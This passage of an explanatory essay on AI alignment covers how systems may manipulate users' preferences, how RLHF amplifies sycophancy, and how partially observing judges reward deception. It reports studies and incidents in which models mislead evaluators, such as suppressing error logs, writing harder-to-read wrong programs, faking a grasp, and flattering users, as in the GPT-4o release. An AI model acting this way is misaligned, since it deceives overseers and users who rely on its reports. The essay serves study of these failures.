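Doing nothing earns 0, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple worlds with one irreversible change of preferences. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if it can earn a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one.

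They compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. The table applies them to a Bob who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Whose evaluation counts | Does the system convert Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Yes, if it plans three steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Yes, even in one step | Ignores everything he thought before |
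| Bob at the start | No | Would keep a Bob who began as a believer from changing his mind |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | No | Gives up on helping him improve beyond that |
| Bob at each moment, with all influence forbidden | No | May leave the system little it can do |
| Bob now, with no thought for the future | No | Can still reward clickbait |
| One chosen version of Bob | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
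| Every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | No | Often permits only doing nothing |

Some existing systems resemble these rows, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the matches are approximate. A recommender system trained to collect clicks over time is close to the first row. RLHF is close to the second, because raters judge a reply after reading it, and a chatbot can influence that judgement by flattering them or leaving something out. Learning a reward model once and then optimising for it over a long time is closer to the third.

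The mathematician's preferences could change as Bob's did. Gowers did not enjoy watching a model solve problems he had worked on. An assistant that gives mathematicians proofs would score poorly at first. If they got used to it and no longer wanted to prove things themselves, it would score well, because it would then be satisfying their preferences exactly.

Bob's scores alone don't show whether such a change is bad. A child who hates her first violin lesson and loves all the later ones could have the same scores, and most people would want the teacher to keep teaching her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not contain enough information to show which influence is acceptable.

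They also adapt a case from Parfit that bears on life projects. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant encourages him and he becomes one, he dislikes the life. An objective that follows his first preferences keeps him writing against his will, while one that follows his current preferences lets him stop. Neither rule works for commitments in general, because a promise should still bind a person after some changes in what she wants, but nobody should have to spend a lifetime on an ambition she had at nineteen.

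An essay on the website Reducing Suffering defends preference-based objectives against the standard horror stories about machine ethics. It argues that a machine built to fulfil preferences won't bring about an outcome if "nobody wants that", and that it will let people govern themselves if they want to, unless stronger preferences stand in the way. This is a good answer when people's wishes stay fixed, but it fails for Bob because by the end he does want the outcome.

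Defenders can reply that people have preferences about influence too. The mathematician may want nobody to wean her off proving theorems, and Russell's wide definition includes that wish. Carroll and colleagues agree that a model in which people could evaluate changes in their own preferences would capture more of what makes influence legitimate. Such a model would still need a rule for whose evaluation counts, because the mathematician may be glad of the change once it has happened.

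### What people would want if they knew more

Some AI researchers have proposed the same correction for ignorance that many desire theorists make. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applied it to humanity as a whole. The correction works well for simple mistakes. If the mathematician asks for help with a false lemma that she would drop if she knew, the assistant should tell her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that systems could go somewhat further by modelling how people reason and inferring what they would come to want after more thought.

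The method becomes less reliable the more the imagined person differs from the real one. To compare a life of proving theorems with a life of raising horses, she would need to know vividly what each is like. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that no one could appreciate all her possible lives in this way, partly because living some of them would change how she saw the others. Her final preference might also depend on the order in which she learned about them, and then there would be no single answer to what she would want.

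In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a related reason for caution. He thinks that a large loss is more likely than a large gain where our preferences are not well defined, and that we should therefore avoid futures so strange that our moral categories break down. He doesn't mean that we should avoid all great changes.

To idealise someone's preferences, the designer must also decide what counts as an error. The translator already knows that nobody is waiting for the diary, so more information may not change her commitment. If the designer also removes biases, her loyalty to a dead man might be among them. The idealised translator stops work if the designer classes that loyalty as a bias, and continues otherwise. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, either decision privileges one version of the person. Even the right choice can have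 an unwelcome result. If the ideal Derek wants to be a poet, the system will make the actual Derek a poet even though he hates it.

People's preferences sometimes change without their learning any fact or correcting any mistake. A mathematician, for example, may come to care more about teaching than about theorems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change and point out that the later preferences are no more informed than the earlier ones.

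### Preferences as evidence of something else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that these problems come from treating preferences as the basic thing. They describe four theses that AI researchers often assume, though few researchers hold all four explicitly:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
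3. To align a system with one person is to make it satisfy her preferences as far as it can.
4. To align a system with many people is to make it satisfy their combined preferences.

Against the first thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another, whereas concepts such as honesty, beauty and helpfulness also describe the thing they evaluate. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several such concepts, weighs those evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked.

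Two people can make the same choice for different reasons, and those reasons affect what they choose when circumstances change. Suppose two mathematicians both refuse a finished proof from an assistant. One wants to understand why the theorem is true, and the other wants the proof to be her own work. If the assistant then offers to explain the proof line by line, the first should accept and the second should refuse again. A system that had recorded only the refusals would have no basis for treating them differently, but one that had also recorded the reasons could predict both responses.

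Armstrong gives a well-known defence of the second thesis, arguing that demands for consistency push any set of preferences towards a utility function and that an agent without one loses value. The usual example is someone who pays for a series of trades and ends up with something worse than she started with. In reply, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Elliott Thornley and others showing that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid such losses, as long as it never accepts something worse than an option it has already turned down. They add that utility theory predicts little by itself, because even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function.

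If preferences rest on values, the third thesis looks doubtful too. Preferences are then evidence of what a system should aim at, as Aristotle's view of the novelist already implied, and that evidence can be incomplete, out of date or produced by the system itself.

A defender can accept much of this and still keep preferences as the target. Russell's definition already includes whatever the mathematician cares about, with all its conditions, so her reasons could help a system work out which preferences she has. When the magazine Noema argued that alignment must recognise plural and even incommensurable values, Russell replied in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he didn't disagree, but that this was "far from impossible to handle". His reply is strong on representation, because a sufficiently detailed preference over whole histories can express nearly any value, except where the person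 has no ranking. But "satisfy her preferences" then gives a designer very little guidance. Most of the designer's task is to decide which of her wishes the system should act on, and that means answering the questions about scope, influence and error that the definition was meant to leave to her.

### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role instead of with preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. As they describe it, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When she can't compare her options, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is better. It puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, and it lets those values change without manipulating them.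 It also refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

Such an assistant would ask the mathematician before solving her problem, because good assistants don't take over other people's work uninvited. It wouldn't need an estimate of p to justify asking. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, it would still need to learn what she wants in order to help her. The standard governs what it does with that knowledge.

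Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already rely partly on such standards. In RLHF, developers usually ask raters how helpful, harmless or truthful a reply is, so the raters are mostly judging it against a standard rather than reporting what they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards for each role, so that people with different values can agree on how a tutor or a research assistant should behave without agreeing on what makes a life good.

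A defender of preferences will ask where the standards get their authority. If they bind because people have agreed to them, then they still rest on what people want, in the form of preferences about rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that a fair agreement needs reasons each side can accept, and that a majority's wishes alone don't provide those. The practical objections are harder to answer. Our existing idea of a good assistant comes from human assistants, who could rarely have proved their employer's theorem overnight, so it gives little guidance on how much help is too much. A graduate student and a company with a deadline would also want different standards from the same system. Somebody also has to check whether the assistant followed the standards, and in history C the mathematician can't do that herself.

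## Learning values from what human judges can observe

A person who checks an assistant's work sees some of what it did and has to guess the rest, yet developers train assistants largely on such people's judgments. Developers who want an objective that ranks sound proofs above flawed ones may end up with one that ranks proofs by how they look to the person judging them.

### From comparisons to a reward

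RLHF turns people's judgements into a reward in four steps:

1. The system writes two outputs for the same request, such as two proofs of a lemma.
2. A judge looks at both and picks the one she prefers.
3. Developers fit a reward model, r, to many such choices.
4. They train the system to produce outputs that r scores highly.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It is the Boltzmann model from the translator's job offers, applied to a judge's choice between outputs a and b:

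P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a judge picks a is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if a scores one point more than b, and to 0.95 if a scores three points more. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. If they picked a in 73 of 100 comparisons with b, the fit puts a about one point above b. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. Once developers have fitted r, they can use it to score outputs that nobody has read, and they can run the fourth step for as long as they like.

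At the second step, the judge compares only what is on her screen, and r is learned only from her choices, so neither depends directly on the outside world. If one proof relies on a faulty computer check and the fault doesn't show, her choice can't reflect it, and more training on r won't recover that information. The procedure also doesn't favour any particular values, as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues point out in *Positive Alignment* (2026).

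Training can also enlarge a small bias in the judges' choices. Suppose judges pick a flattering reply over a frank one 62 per cent of the time. The fitted score, r, is then about 0.5 higher for the flattering reply. Developers usually penalise the system for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the optimal system multiplies the earlier probability of each reply by exp(k × r) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. A system that flattered in 20 per cent of its replies before training would flatter in 29 per cent at k = 1, 65 per cent at k = 4 and 97 per cent at k = 10.

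*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if the learned reward scores agreeing replies higher on average than others. The paper also proposes a change to training that prevents the increase. This change requires a way to recognise agreement, which is easier to spot in a reply than a hidden mistake. Other biases can enter the learned reward in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in the judge's own state can also bias it, whatever the reply says about her beliefs.

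### Judges who see part of what happened

Earlier theory assumed that the judge sees everything. If she does, and if her choices follow the formula, then enough comparisons reveal how she values every course of events, up to a constant that makes no difference to what the system should do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, asked what happens when she sees only part of it. They make four assumptions:

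- The system knows the full state of the world, while the judge gets observations, and the same events always produce the same observations.
- She forms a belief about what happened, and her choices follow the formula above, applied to the value she expects given that belief.
- The developers' algorithm treats her choices as if she had seen everything.
- There are enough comparisons to learn her choice probabilities exactly.

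Real judges are less consistent than the second assumption implies. Developers also usually pool comparisons from many people, which creates further problems.

Write V(h) for the value the judge would put on a history h if she knew all about it, and O(h) for what she observes. Under these assumptions, training doesn't recover V. It recovers the value she expects when she sees O(h), and the best policy by that measure is the one whose results look best to her on average. The learned objective therefore has the form

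U(h) = g(O(h)),

which is the form of an experience-based objective with the judge's observations in place of everyone's experience. If O(A) = O(B) = O(C), the mathematician's three histories get the same score again. This happens even if every judge thinks it matters a great deal whether the theorem is true and who proved it.

Suppose two assistants write proofs. The first succeeds 60 per cent of the time and looks successful 60 per cent of the time. The second succeeds 50 per cent of the time but looks successful 80 per cent of the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the judge scores each attempt by how it looks.

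| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True average value | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average value as it looks to the judge | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of comparisons won if the judge knew the truth | 55% | 45% |
| Share of comparisons won on appearances | 40% | 60% |

The last two rows compare randomly paired attempts, one from each assistant, with ties split evenly. Training on these comparisons moves the system towards the second assistant's behaviour. For every hundred theorems, the system then produces ten fewer real proofs, while the judge believes it produces twenty more. Collecting more comparisons only reinforces the wrong ranking.

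Lang and colleagues name two failures that can produce such a result. A simple identity shows where they come from. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If every real success of the second assistant looks like one, its figures are 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.3 − 0. If training settles on a policy that looks better than the best one but is worth less, the judge must either overestimate that policy more than the best one or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the system gives up some real value to make a good impression.

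Lang and colleagues' running example is an assistant that installs software while the judge reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and suppressed the errors. If she thinks suppression is unlikely enough, training rewards the assistant for suppressing errors. If she is very suspicious of a short log, the assistant may instead learn to print pages of detail that she would rather not read. They compare this padding to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

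Overjustification can also reduce the number of proofs. Suppose the judge is wary and credits the first assistant with only 50 of its 60 successes. A third assistant spends so long documenting its work that it succeeds only 55 times, but she recognises all 55. The third assistant then scores higher in training, although it proves less.

A developer who knows that the judge has a limited view could build that into the learner. This helps, but it may leave the values undetermined. Suppose that a judge who sees an apparently finished proof is 90 per cent sure that it is sound, and that her choices show she values what she sees at 9. She may value a sound proof at 10 and one with a hidden error at 0, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Or she may value both at 9, because she cares only about how things seem. In either case she would value a proof with an obvious error at 0, in the second because it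 would disappoint her. Her choices would be the same in every comparison, so the learner can't determine from them whether she values achievement or only the experience of it.

Some problems have no such ambiguity, and for these Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors about her values. They also ran four small simulations of the installation examples, and ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. A learner that took the judge's view into account found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The simulated judge's beliefs were known exactly, and no developer can expect to know a real person's beliefs that precisely.

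### Approval without correctness

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who watched it on a screen. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be grasping the object. Lang and colleagues cite this as an example of evaluators misreading what they saw.

With language models, a judge may have all the information she needs but too little time to take it in. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students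 who knew the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. For each task, they assessed outputs on 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each output.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's assessments of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general comparisons of chatbots by visitors to a public website. For programming, they had too few human assessments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The results of these tests agreed with the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students agreed with each other.

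| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three, but the models had become better at persuading people. On the reading task, they made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the new model's program passed every test a student wrote but 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program.

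Careless judging doesn't explain these results, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by present standards, and the judges could only say how confident they were that an output was correct. More time or more detailed feedback might have helped them. But a mathematician with 250,000 pages to check has a harder task than a reader with three minutes and one passage.

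### Flattering assistants

An assistant can also mislead people about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

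Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a critical assistant. Those who talked to the flattering assistant rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

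RLHF learns from ratings like these. A man who has let a friend down may want to know whether he owes an apology, yet give the highest rating to a reply saying he doesn't. The experiments had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from how harsh the critical assistant seemed. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what they later did.

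OpenAI met the problem in ChatGPT, a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025 it released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

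OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the ratings were good, and decided to give more weight to what its testers noticed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. The testers had noticed something that thousands of approving users missed, perhaps because the testers compared the replies with a description of how the model should behave rather than with what they wanted to hear.

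Anthropic took a more targeted approach a year later. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Claude gave way more often when people argued with it. The company wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways, had Claude produce two replies to each, and used another copy of the model to grade the replies against its published principles. When it replayed real conversations about relationships in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

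Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the whole improvement, because much else changed between the two models. Anthropic's 9 per cent also isn't comparable with the 51 per cent of Cheng and colleagues, who looked only at people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Replacing a judge who wants to hear that she is right with a grader that has no stake in the quarrel removes one source of bias. But the grader still has access only to the conversation, so it can detect that the assistant sided with a woman after hearing only her account, but can't check whether her account was true.

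### Valuing things that nobody observes

It is hard to say what it would mean to solve this problem by asking judges to rate the world itself instead of what they see. John Wentworth explains why in *The Pointers Problem*. People understand the world through a mental model made up mostly of latent variables, which are features they infer and never observe directly. A woman sees light and colour and infers a tree, or sees a smile and infers that her friend is happy. Wentworth claims that human values concern these inferred things. The woman wants her friend to be happy, which is different from wanting to see him smile or wanting to believe that he is happy.

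In one example, a man ranks possible worlds using pictures an AI system shows him. In one of these worlds, a genocide is going on in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as high as a similar one without a genocide. If a few pictures of other worlds do include mass graves, probably in news reports, he ranks those worlds low. The system may infer that he wants mass killings kept out of the news. Having him rank the system's possible actions instead would not help much, because he can't foresee all their consequences.

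His choices can't settle the matter either, because they depend on his beliefs about the latent variables and not on what those variables really are. They also reveal little about whether he cares about things he can't affect, such as the happiness of people he will never meet. So the system has to work out which features of the real world his concepts refer to. If it adopted his model of the world, it would share his mistakes, but his concepts may have no counterpart in its own, more accurate model. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The translator would be in that position if she hoped that her dead friend was watching her finish his diary.

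Some concepts are easier to learn. Wentworth argues that a system with a very different model of the world could still identify trees, because they form a recurring pattern that helps with prediction. "The theorem is true" should be at least as easy, since mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. "She proved it herself" is harder, because it is hard for a reward machine to identify which of an assistant's hints count as contributions, and the mathematician may not have decided that herself yet.

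One reason for optimism is that current language models can explain the difference between proving a theorem and wrongly believing one has proved it, so they have evidently learned much of what people mean by such words. But a system can represent a distinction that its reward ignores, as in the dispute over Hibbard's smiley faces.

### Which remedies would expose a false achievement or a broken promise

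*RLHS* (2025) proposes improving the evidence from ratings of an assistant's advice by asking for them later. A shopper who rates an assistant right after it recommends a camera is rating her own guess about the camera, so the assistant can get a higher rating by making her hopeful. In RLHS, a model simulates what happens after she buys it, and she, or another model standing in for her, gives the rating after seeing the simulated result. This would help against many kinds of flattery, because bad advice often shows in its results. It does not help with history B if the simulation shows only what the mathematician herself would ever learn. If the simulation also revealed the hidden error, she might rate B low, but a designer would have to make sure that she was judging the error and not her disappointment at hearing of it.

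Developers can also help judges, for example by using a second system to divide a long proof into parts, write test cases, criticise the argument or debate it with another system. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried such methods on errors that mislead people. They also tested a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

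When a result can be checked mechanically, the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's impression. For example, a checker can verify a proof written in Lean, and replacing the faulty program in history B with a sound formal check would expose the error. The check has to cover the right claim, since a program can pass two simple tests and fail the rest. A sound formal check would also pass the assistant's proof in history C.

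Commitments raise the same difficulties. Suppose the translator falls behind and lets an assistant draft the last notebook of the diary, on the understanding that it will leave nothing out. The assistant drops forty dull entries. She doesn't notice, and nobody else will read the book, so she believes she has kept her promise to her friend when she hasn't.

| Remedy | B: hidden error | C: the assistant's proof passes as hers | Forty entries missing |
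|---|---|---|---|
| Later judgement | Only if someone finds the error | Only if the assistant's part comes out | Only if someone compares the texts |
| Assisted judge | If the helper examines the computer check itself | If the helper can see what the assistant contributed | By comparing draft and diary |
| Checkable result | With a sound formal check | No | By counting the entries |

Full inspection takes a lot of resources, so a developer might reserve it for a random sample. Lang and colleagues mention mixing evaluations that take more and fewer resources in this way. For the first two proof-writing assistants, suppose that inspectors thoroughly examine a fraction f of all attempts. If they only correct the score, the second assistant averages 0.8 − 0.3f, which drops below the first assistant's 0.6 only when f exceeds two thirds. If each false success they catch scores −4 instead of 1,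 the average becomes 0.8 − 1.5f, and inspecting about one attempt in seven is enough. This assumes that inspectors always find the truth and that the system can't tell which attempts they will inspect.

Inspecting the finished work can't always reveal how it came about. If the assistant had also promised to keep the diary confidential and then sent it to someone, the translation would look the same. Only a record of what the assistant did at the time would show the breach, or its part in history C. Someone else must keep that record, because otherwise the judge would again be relying on the assistant's account. A record detailed enough to settle who had which idea would also include every step the mathematician took, even false starts she might prefer to keep private.

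## Combining the preferences of many people

Developers usually train one assistant on comparisons from many people, who may want different things from it. Suppose ten people ask for help with an essay. Seven would slightly prefer to receive a finished one. The other three are committed to writing their own and want only comments on their drafts. If the assistant must treat all ten alike, its developers need a rule for combining the ten people's preferences. That rule can leave out what matters to the three, even if the developers know exactly what each person wants.

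### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The most familiar rule is to add up everyone's utility, and the economist John Harsanyi gave its best-known defence in 1955. His theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with premises that amount to these:

1. How good a prospect is for each person follows expected utility theory. That is, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect is the one with the higher probability-weighted average.
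2. How good a prospect is overall follows the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this ex-ante Pareto.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The proof is short for two people, such as the mathematician and the translator. Let each woman's utility run from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best, and let W(m, t) be the overall value when the mathematician gets m and the translator gets t, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives them m and t, and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives the mathematician m and the translator 0, while tails gives the mathematician 0 and the translator t. Each woman has the same chances in both tosses, so by premise 3 the tosses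 are equally good overall:

½W(m, t) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(m, 0) + ½W(0, t), so W(m, t) = W(m, 0) + W(0, t).

Getting m for certain is also as good for the mathematician as a probability m of her best outcome, so W(m, 0) = m × W(1, 0). The same holds for the translator. Overall value is therefore am + bt, where a and b are fixed weights. If we also assume that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, we can put everyone's utility on one scale with equal weights.

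Sen objected that these utilities come from the value of risky prospects and may not measure well-being. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, but two people with 10 and 0 units have about 3.2, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, she thinks it is indeterminate what counts as an amount of well-being, and that measuring it by expected utility is a plausible way to settle this.

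### Which premise to reject

Harsanyi's theorem assumes nothing about what makes a life good. The mathematician's utility can be higher when her proof is correct than when it contains a hidden error, and the total will then be higher too. Someone who thinks achievement is good for the person who achieves it can therefore accept every premise.

The translator's promise is harder to account for. Nobody else would gain if she finished the diary, and she would be better off if she stopped. Premise 3 then implies that it would be better overall for her to stop. Anyone who disagrees has to reject the premise or count keeping the promise as a benefit to her, which raises Overvold's problem about self-sacrifice again. Harsanyi intended the premise to have this effect, because he wanted to exclude what he called "impersonal cultural values".

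If she thinks no fee could justify breaking the promise, the problem lies in premise 1. Expected utility theory's continuity axiom implies that if a fee would be an improvement, it is worth taking some small enough risk of a much worse outcome to get it. Someone who would not break a promise for any fee may deny this. Another axiom, completeness, requires that for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Options that are "on a par" in Chang's sense violate it.

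Even if we accept all the premises, we still have to measure achievement on the same scale as everything else. One method that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss is to work out how much pleasure would make up for a missing achievement. This assumes that each good adds the same amount of value whatever else a life contains. That assumption is false on Yudkowsky's view of discovery, in which a proof that gives nobody any joy is worth nothing.

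### What a list of utilities leaves out

Sen called the view that we should judge outcomes by people's utilities alone *welfarism*. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979) he set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing that we should judge acts by their consequences. A welfarist objective for n people has the form

U(h) = F(u₁(h), …, uₙ(h)).

Two histories with the same list of utilities therefore get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. This requirement is less restrictive than an experience-based objective, because each person's utility can depend on who did what.

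Suppose the mathematician has a rival. In one history she publishes first, and he is disappointed. In another she steals his notebooks. If her utility is 8 and his is 5 in both histories, a welfarist must call the histories equally good. These numbers don't show whether she violated his rights, what her motive was or how she came to be ahead. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes moral principles in general as rules that make certain kinds of information "inadmissible". He includes theories on which people are entitled to things because of how they acquired them. Those theories need the information that welfarism excludes.

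Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, add that utilitarianism loses more information when it sums the list, because the total doesn't show who has what. They write that it treats people as "locations of their respective utilities", much as a study of national petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks. They also object to reduction, their term for treating ideals, interests and passing desires all as preferences of varying strength. Reduction would turn the three writers' commitment into a strong liking for comments.

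A welfarist can reply that being robbed is bad for the rival in itself, so his utility should be lower in the second history. Widening the notion of utility this way works well for achievement, since proving a theorem is plausibly good for the person who proves it, but it works less well for rights. The economist Peter Hammond revised utilities to account for rights and conceded that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences". Sen and Williams doubt that such a theory should still be called utilitarianism. A designer who used it would have to decide how bad each wrong was before adding up utilities, so the sum would no longer determine how much rights count against other things.

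### Preferences about how other people live

Suppose the seven think the three are being too fussy, and each of the seven would gain 0.2 of satisfaction for each of the three who had to accept a finished essay. If a writer would lose 1 by accepting it, the seven would together gain 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. Maximising total satisfaction would then mean overruling her about her own work, even though the seven can already have whatever essays they like.

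In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed ignoring such preferences. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He thought that counting external preferences would count some people twice. In the example, each of the seven would influence the decisions about three other people's essays as well as her own. Under Dworkin's rule, the 1.4 is not counted, so the decision follows the writer's own preference.

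His rule also excludes preferences that few people would call meddling. The translator's friend wanted somebody to finish his work, and a novelist wants people to read her book. Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences, such as envy, malice and sadism. Sen and Williams point out that these are hard to define formally. If an antisocial preference is one directed against other people's preferences, Harsanyi's own objection to envy would qualify. They think he was really making a moral judgement about which preferences deserve respect, and adding up preferences was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

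### How a reward model counts votes

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons usually don't choose a rule for combining them, but the training applies one anyway. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the data leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing. They proved that if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, the standard method ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it.

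With only two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so suppose the assistant in the essay case could also offer a reading list or a style guide. The table assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that we can compare them across people.

| | Finished essay | Comments on a draft | Reading list | Style guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the seven | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
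| Utility for each of the three | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Borda points without the style guide | 14 | 13 | 3 | – |
| Borda points with the style guide | 21 | 23 | 13 | 3 |
| Summed utility | 4.2 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The finished essay beats every other option by seven to three in a majority vote. Comments have the highest total utility, because the three gain far more from them than the seven lose. The Borda winner depends on whether the style guide is on the list, although nobody wants the guide much and adding it doesn't change how anyone ranks the other options. With the guide included, Borda does not choose the finished essay, even though the essay beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this known weakness of the rule. It also notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range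 of possible outputs and keeps changing as developers collect data. The other outputs on the list can therefore affect whether the three get the option they prefer.

The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If two of the seven pretended to like comments least, comments would drop from 23 points to 19 and the finished essay would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. Training on users' choices teaches the assistant to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them. The researchers also prove that comparisons don't, in general, contain enough information to rank options by average utility. If hidden differences between people affect every option in the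 same random way, the learned ranking is usually right. The essay case doesn't meet that condition, because the three disagree with the others specifically about who should write.

So far we have assumed that people always choose what they prefer. If they sometimes choose the other option, the strength of their preferences affects the results. Suppose each option's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is β times its utility, where β again measures consistency. At β = 5, each of the seven picks the finished essay over comments only 62 per cent of the time, the three almost never pick it, and comments win 56 per cent of all comparisons. At β = 20, the seven pick the finished essay more often, and it wins 62 per cent of all comparisons. So when raters are more consistent, it can be harder to detect that a minority cares much more.

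### If the three refuse to give a number

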